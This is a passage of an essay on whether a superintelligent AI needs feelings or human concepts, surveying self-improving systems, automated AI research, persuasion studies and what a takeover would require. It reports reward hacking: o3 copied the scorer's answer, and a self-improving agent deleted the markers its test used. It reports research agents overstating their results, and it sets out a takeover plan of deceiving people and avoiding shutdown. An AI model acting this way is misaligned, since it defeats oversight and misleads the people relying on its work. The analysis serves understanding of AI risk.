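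Reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by cheating, fits the second explanation better. In June 2025, the research organisation METR reported several cases involving OpenAI's model o3. In one, o3 was supposed to make a program run faster, but it searched the scoring software for the correct answer already computed there and returned that instead. METR asked o3 ten times whether behaviour like this was what the user wanted, and it answered no every time.

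So o3 could apply the concept of what a user wants, at least when someone asked. Its training had apparently rewarded high scores however it got them, and it cheated despite having the concept. This is a small, real example of the genie that knows but doesn't care, although o3 was pursuing a high test score, not control of the world. Better understanding would have helped o3 judge what the user wanted and also predict which kinds of cheating the user would notice.

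## What self-improvement and large physical change require

When o3 cheated, it was supposed to be speeding up a program that METR had given it. A machine that improves itself does much the same work on its own software. The machine in Bostrom's story becomes far better at this than human engineers, and then it rebuilds the planet. Improving software and rebuilding a planet require different knowledge, so a machine without feelings or human concepts might manage one and fail at the other.

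### The self-improvement loop

A self-improving system proposes a change to itself, tests the changed version and keeps it if it scores higher, then repeats the process from the better version. It needs a description of itself that it can edit, a way of finding promising changes, a test that measures the right thing and enough computing power.

For a system to keep improving itself, each version has to find changes that the last one missed. An optimising compiler, for example, turns the code people write into fast machine code. Programmers can run a new compiler on its own code to get a compiler that works faster. But if they use the faster one to compile the same code again, they get an identical copy, and the improvement stops.

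The machine also needs a self-model, because it can't repair its memory without information about how the memory works and where the memory has failed. The self-model could be a copy of the machine's code and a log of its past mistakes. The machine has to be able to use this information in reasoning and action, as in Block's access consciousness, but it doesn't need to feel anything when it reads the log.

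People can work on themselves this way too. In 1961, Leonid Rogozov, a Soviet doctor in Antarctica, took out his own appendix under local anaesthetic. He needed to know where the appendix was, and it helped that he had numbed the place where he cut. (He was awake and no doubt frightened, so this shows only that information about a part of yourself can do the work of sensations from it.)

### Gödel machines

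The strictest version of the loop comes from Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*. His imagined machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world as well as it can, and the other searches for mathematical proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment and all the starting software, including the searcher itself. Another axiom defines the machine's utility, which is usually the total reward r it can expect from now until the end of its life at time T, given its own state s and the environment:

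$$u(s, Env) = E\Big[\sum_{\tau=\text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\ \Big|\ s, Env\Big]$$

The machine replaces its software only when it has proved that

$$u(\text{switch to the new program now}) > u(\text{keep the old program and go on searching})$$

The right-hand side keeps the machine from accepting a rewrite when waiting would earn more. Suppose the machine earns 100 points a day and has 1,000 days left. It finds a rewrite that would earn 120 points a day but delete the proof searcher, so switching now would earn 120,000 points. If the searcher would otherwise take another 100 days to find a rewrite that earns 150 points a day, waiting would earn 100 × 100 + 900 × 150, or 145,000 points. Since switching now would earn less, the machine can't prove that it should switch, and it keeps searching.

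The same rule protects its goal, because it can replace its utility function only after proving that the replacement would be useful according to the current one. The paperclip factory's machine evaluated changes to its goal in this way too.

Schmidhuber calls the Gödel machine "conscious", but only in the sense that it can inspect and change everything it does. He also remarks that nobody had yet shown that consciousness helps to solve problems. A Gödel machine includes a full description of itself, whereas AIXI's design leaves the agent outside its own world. Because that description consists entirely of axioms, the Gödel machine is a better formal example than AIXI of self-improvement without feeling.

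The Gödel machine is still a long way from a practical design. The logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some helpful changes because it can't prove they would help. Schmidhuber adds that a machine with limited time can't use improvements whose proofs take too long to find. And if the machine's axioms misdescribe the world, it could prove that a disastrous change is a good one.

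### Programs that improve programs

Engineers have had more success by replacing proofs with experiments. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose programs and automatic evaluators run and score them. The system stores the programs and prompts the models with the more promising ones to get new ideas. One of its scheduling rules has saved an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power. AlphaEvolve also helped to improve the Gemini models it runs on by making a key calculation 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

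A 1% gain is valuable to Google, but doubling the speed of training would take about 70 such gains, compounded. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system had become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips by the following year, and engineers had built one of its circuit designs into the next generation. The system can work only on problems where a computer can score the answers.

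*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that is closer to true self-improvement, because it edits the code that does the editing. It starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with two tools for running commands and changing files. The agent reads the logs of its own failures, suggests a new feature and adds it to its code. The system then tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks and, if it does well, gives it longer tests. The system discards agents that can no longer edit code and keeps the rest in an archive. It picks the next parent from this archive, and is most likely to pick an agent that performs well and has few offspring.

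After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best one. In a comparison run, the first agent did all the editing, and progress soon levelled off, so the later agents do seem to have been better at making improvements.

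But the language model itself never changed, the agents couldn't alter the procedure for choosing parents, and people had written the tests. In a side experiment, the team asked the system to stop agents from pretending to have used tools. One agent got a high score by removing the markers the test used to detect this.

Other researchers have tried changing the model itself. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model edited some of its 27 billion weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. It could test each edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. The best edit raised its score on new maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session began with the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves.

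All these systems find improvements, but none has begun runaway self-improvement. Wen's survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found that some systems can, in limited settings, improve how they produce later improvements. Nobody has yet shown that this process can reliably accelerate.

### How much AI research can AI do?

A machine that improved itself without help would have to do the work of a whole AI company, including deciding what to try. Owen and Bye tested this for the research group Epoch AI in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). They asked two models to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one, and gave each 3,000 hours on a graphics processor, the kind of chip AI companies use for training. They compared the results with a method people had recently published, which neither model had seen.

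OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then overstated the success and originality of their work in their reports. Newer models whose training had probably included the human paper also fell short, though GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the published method. Fable 5 failed to match the original result even when Owen and Bye gave it the paper, so coming up with ideas was not the only difficulty.

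In another test, Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and a budget of $3,000. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents had some ideas that impressed the researchers who wrote the papers, but dropped them after quick checks on poor data. After that, the agents rarely changed course, and they responded to criticism by adding caveats. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the original researchers rejected both agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Neither agent spent half its money, and one announced that it had finished with seven hours left.

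Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew which work was the machine's. Agents do much better when a task has a clear measure of success. In an experiment at Anthropic, two human researchers closed 23% of a performance gap in a week. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 total hours of work and about $18,000 of computing.

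OpenAI's own figures also show rapid progress on smaller tasks. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success at research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. They succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor a training run but only 25% of attempts to write code for running finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) points out that some of the rise may come from researchers handing over different tasks. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for training GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, a few weeks later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent.

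The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models improved about 1.9 times as fast over the past year as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It also reports that staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive.

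People may overestimate their own productivity, and the best model was new, so it could not have affected most of the year. But even accurate estimates would not mean that research as a whole went 12 times faster. If AI does a share p of the work k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

If AI did 80% of the work a hundred times faster, research would go only about 4.8 times faster. To get much further, AI would have to take over the remaining 20%, which might include waiting for experiments to finish. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would soon stop the acceleration. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

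### What the agents are missing

A human researcher who has spent days on a dead end gets bored or uneasy, and that may make her stop. The agents may have failed because they had no such feeling, but they also lacked an effective substitute, such as a rule that made them start afresh after three bad reviews. An engineer could add that rule without taking a view on consciousness. If agents with the rule still failed in the same way, the lack of a feeling would become a slightly more plausible explanation.

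OpenAI's figures are some evidence that research of this kind doesn't need experience. The models' success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months. Nobody has given any reason to believe that the models began to have experiences during that time, so a lack of experience probably wasn't what had held them back. The tasks they still fail may require it.

Missing concepts explain some of the failures, but not the worst ones. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning its experiments "purely to fish for better checkpoints", which suggests it could tell a real result from a lucky one. The agents in Kirgis's study reviewed their own drafts and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. In both cases, the agents had the relevant concepts but did not act on them. Some of OpenAI's researchers say that agents lack "research taste". This might be a missing concept, if taste means sorting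 good ideas from bad ones as an expert does. It might also be a skill that comes from finishing many projects, and the agents' training may have included few that lasted more than a day or two.

None of these systems resembles an alien optimiser. The Darwin Gödel Machine's proposals come from a language model that learned to program from code and explanations that people wrote, although the loop itself contains no human concepts beyond its tests. People also chose the goals and decided what counted as success. AlphaZero needed no human examples because the rules of a game provide a perfect test, but no one knows of a comparable test for being better at everything. An AI system without human text might need such a test, or it might have to learn from the physical world, which is much slower than learning from a board game.

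### Changing a planet without a plan

Self-improvement can lead to physical change. Schmidhuber imagines a Gödel machine that will run for 100 years and proves that it would do best to spend ten of them building faster hardware from the resources around it. It would need to know a lot about silicon and electricity. But organisms with no concepts caused the largest changes in the earth's history.

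If we assume that bacteria feel nothing, an unfeeling process has already remade the world once. About 2.4 billion years ago, in what geologists call the Great Oxidation Event, oxygen began to build up in an atmosphere that had contained almost none. The oxygen came from cyanobacteria, microbes that use sunlight to split water and give off oxygen as waste. It rusted iron in the rocks and was poisonous to many of the organisms then alive. It probably also destroyed much of the methane that had kept the planet warm, and so may have helped cause an ice age that reached the tropics.

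Cyanobacteria didn't design themselves. Natural selection shaped them, and it isn't conscious. It has its own version of the self-improvement loop, in which mutations produce changes and the organisms that survive pass on the ones that work. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of evolution, in *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, works best for bacteria and plants, because when a peahen chooses a mate by his tail, her experience may well affect which traits are selected.

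Slime moulds can also solve problems that seem to need planning. In 2000, Toshiyuki Nakagaki's team let one spread through a maze with food at two points. It withdrew from the dead ends and left a single tube along the shortest route. Ten years later, Atsushi Tero and colleagues laid out oat flakes arranged like the cities around Tokyo, and a slime mould joined them in a network about as efficient as the region's railways. It does this without a map, because tubes that carry more fluid get thicker and the others wither away.

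More impressively, a group of financial traders can work something out without the group itself being a conscious mind. When the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, shares in all four of its main contractors fell. By the end of the day, Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had lost about 12%, and the other three only about 3% each. An official commission took months to establish that a seal in a booster had failed. Michael Maloney and Harold Mulherin studied the trading in 2003 and couldn't find out how the market had singled out Morton Thiokol. The market as a whole presumably felt nothing, but the traders did, and they knew what a rocket was, so the case is no evidence that a group's members could do without consciousness.

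### Why these examples are not enough

Evolution is extremely slow. In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski put twelve populations of the bacterium E. coli in flasks that contained a little sugar and a lot of citrate, which the bacteria could not eat in the presence of oxygen. One population began to eat the citrate after about 31,500 generations, or roughly 15 years. A person who knew some biochemistry would have recognized immediately that the citrate was a possible food.

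Evolution also can't prepare organisms for anything new. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which used to be the sea and is now sometimes the lights of a car park. Evolution doesn't plan ahead either. In a giraffe, a nerve from the brain to the voice box runs down the neck, round an artery near the heart and back up again, a detour of several metres. The route made sense in the giraffe's fishlike ancestors, and selection could not start again with a better one.

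Cyanobacteria had another advantage, because nothing alive at the time could work out what they were doing and stop them, as people can now. The virus that causes COVID-19 spread around the world in months and killed millions, with no plan and no idea what a person was. But people had read its genetic code within weeks and had vaccines within a year. New variants partly escaped the immunity people had built up, so a process with no understanding can keep up with human opposition for a while. Unlike a superintelligence, the virus couldn't choose its next variant by studying the vaccine factories.

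So large physical change requires neither experience nor an understanding of human concepts. But change fast enough to defeat people probably requires good predictions, and what the machine has to predict depends on the job.

### The jobs in a takeover

| Job | What the machine has to predict | Human concepts it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining metal | Rock, heat and chemical reactions | Physical ones such as heat and weight, or better replacements |
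| Producing energy | Sunlight, fuel and electrical loads | The same |
| Building robots and factories | Materials and its own designs | The same, once it stops buying from people |
| Buying parts and hiring help | Prices, promises and who will keep them | Many social ones, or good substitutes |
| Keeping people from stopping it | What people know, want and suspect | Many social ones, or good substitutes |

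An AI that already had its own mines, power stations and robot factories could perhaps manage with only the first three rows. It might treat people as builders treat ants, and know very little about them. But an AI that starts in a company's data centre depends on people for electricity, repairs and new chips. The machines that print the most advanced chips have more than 100,000 parts, from suppliers in many countries. If an AI killed everyone before it could replace that whole supply chain, it would soon run out of spare parts, before it had made many paperclips.

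Molecular manufacturing, which Bostrom relied on, would let the machine skip much of the chain, but nobody has built it. Without it, the machine would have to start with the steps in the last two rows. These may be easier than they sound, since people will do a lot for a customer who pays on time, and most suppliers never ask what their steel is for. If people became suspicious, the machine would need a much better model of them.

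### Can a machine without feelings model people?

Someone who thinks consciousness is essential could accept that a steelworks can run without it, but still doubt that a machine could fool a wary opponent for months without it. The machine would have to keep track of what the opponent believed, what she wanted and what would make her suspicious. People do this by using their own minds as a model, and perhaps no other method is fast and accurate enough.

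"Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others believe and want. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared language models with 1,907 people on standard tests of this ability. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at recognising false beliefs, hints and misdirection. It did badly at recognising faux pas, such as insulting someone's new curtains without knowing they are new, but mostly because it wouldn't say outright that the speaker didn't know. When the researchers asked whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not, it answered correctly.

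Other tests showed that this was fragile. Tomer Ullman found in 2023 that small changes to a familiar story could make GPT-3.5 answer wrongly. When a transparent bag of popcorn was labelled "chocolate", the model answered that a person looking at the bag would think it contained chocolate. In 2024, Yuling Gu and colleagues gave models stories about people who lacked an important fact, such as a shopper picking up a sealed tube of mouldy crisps. GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly that she was unaware of the mould, but it was right only about half the time about whether she would buy the crisps. Like the research agents, it often failed to use information it already had, and its accuracy rose to about 83% when the researchers reminded it of its first answer.

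Prediction is a more direct test, because a machine has to predict how people will react in order to manipulate them. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States, many of which tested how a message changed people's opinions. The correlation between its predictions and the real effects was 0.85, and it was just as high for studies that had not been published when the model was trained. These effects were averages over large groups, so a machine that can predict how most voters will respond to a leaflet might still be unable to predict what one person, such as the chief engineer of a power station, will do on a given night.

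Studies of persuasion measure its effects on individuals. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, it was more persuasive than a human debater 64% of the time, excluding ties. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid people a bonus for persuading others to choose particular answers in a quiz. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than they were, whether arguing for right or wrong answers.

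In the largest study of AI persuasion, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and using facts about the individual made little difference. This suggests that the models may not persuade people by understanding each of them especially well. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A machine could therefore change minds without anything like empathy, by giving people more information than they could check.

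None of the people in these experiments had much to lose, and few were on their guard. The board game Diplomacy is a little closer to a real struggle, because players negotiate in private and often betray each other. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games against people, scored more than twice the average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. In 2025, however, when Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office, the staff easily talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

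Most of these models are now old, so their failures may no longer tell us much. But if language models feel nothing, their successes still show that a machine without experience can predict and persuade people well in short encounters. Anyone who thinks that months of deception require a conscious mind would have to explain what changes after the first hour. The obvious differences are that longer deception takes more memory and consistency, and engineers can improve both.

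The results are much weaker evidence for the alien optimiser, a machine without human concepts, than for the zombie expert on people. GPT-4 learned about people from their writing, and Cicero learned from games that people had played. The alien optimiser would have to learn to fool its opponents without ever forming a concept of suspicion.

### Laboratories and robots

Even a superintelligence that was brilliant at manipulating people would need some physical means of changing the world. In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. This is the same loop as in self-improvement, but it changes a chemical mixture instead of a program. In 2023, researchers at A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop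 and other chemists then examined the data and argued that it had made no new materials, and that the error came partly from the software misreading its X-ray measurements. The robots had mixed and heated the powders well enough, but the test of what they had made was unreliable, as it was for the agent that removed the markers.

More recent work used a test that is harder to misread. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory measured how much protein each mixture produced, and after six rounds the cost of making the protein had fallen by 40%. People still prepared the chemicals and loaded the machines.

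Factories already contained about 4.7 million robots at the end of 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most repeat a few movements in a place that people have arranged for them. General-purpose robots are at an earlier stage. The company Figure said in 2025 that its humanoid robots had helped build 30,000 cars at a BMW plant, but their job was to load sheet metal into a fixture. That same year, the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms it had never been in, though it often made mistakes. Better software could help with many of these limitations, and a superintelligence might write it quickly. Worn-out gears and motors would still need replacing, and people currently make the replacements.

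The important step would be to build a factory that could copy itself without help, which nobody has done. Living cells prove that self-copying machinery is possible and can work without concepts. If a robot factory took a year to copy itself and each copy did the same, there would be about a billion factories after 30 years. If copying took ten years, reaching that number would take 300 years.
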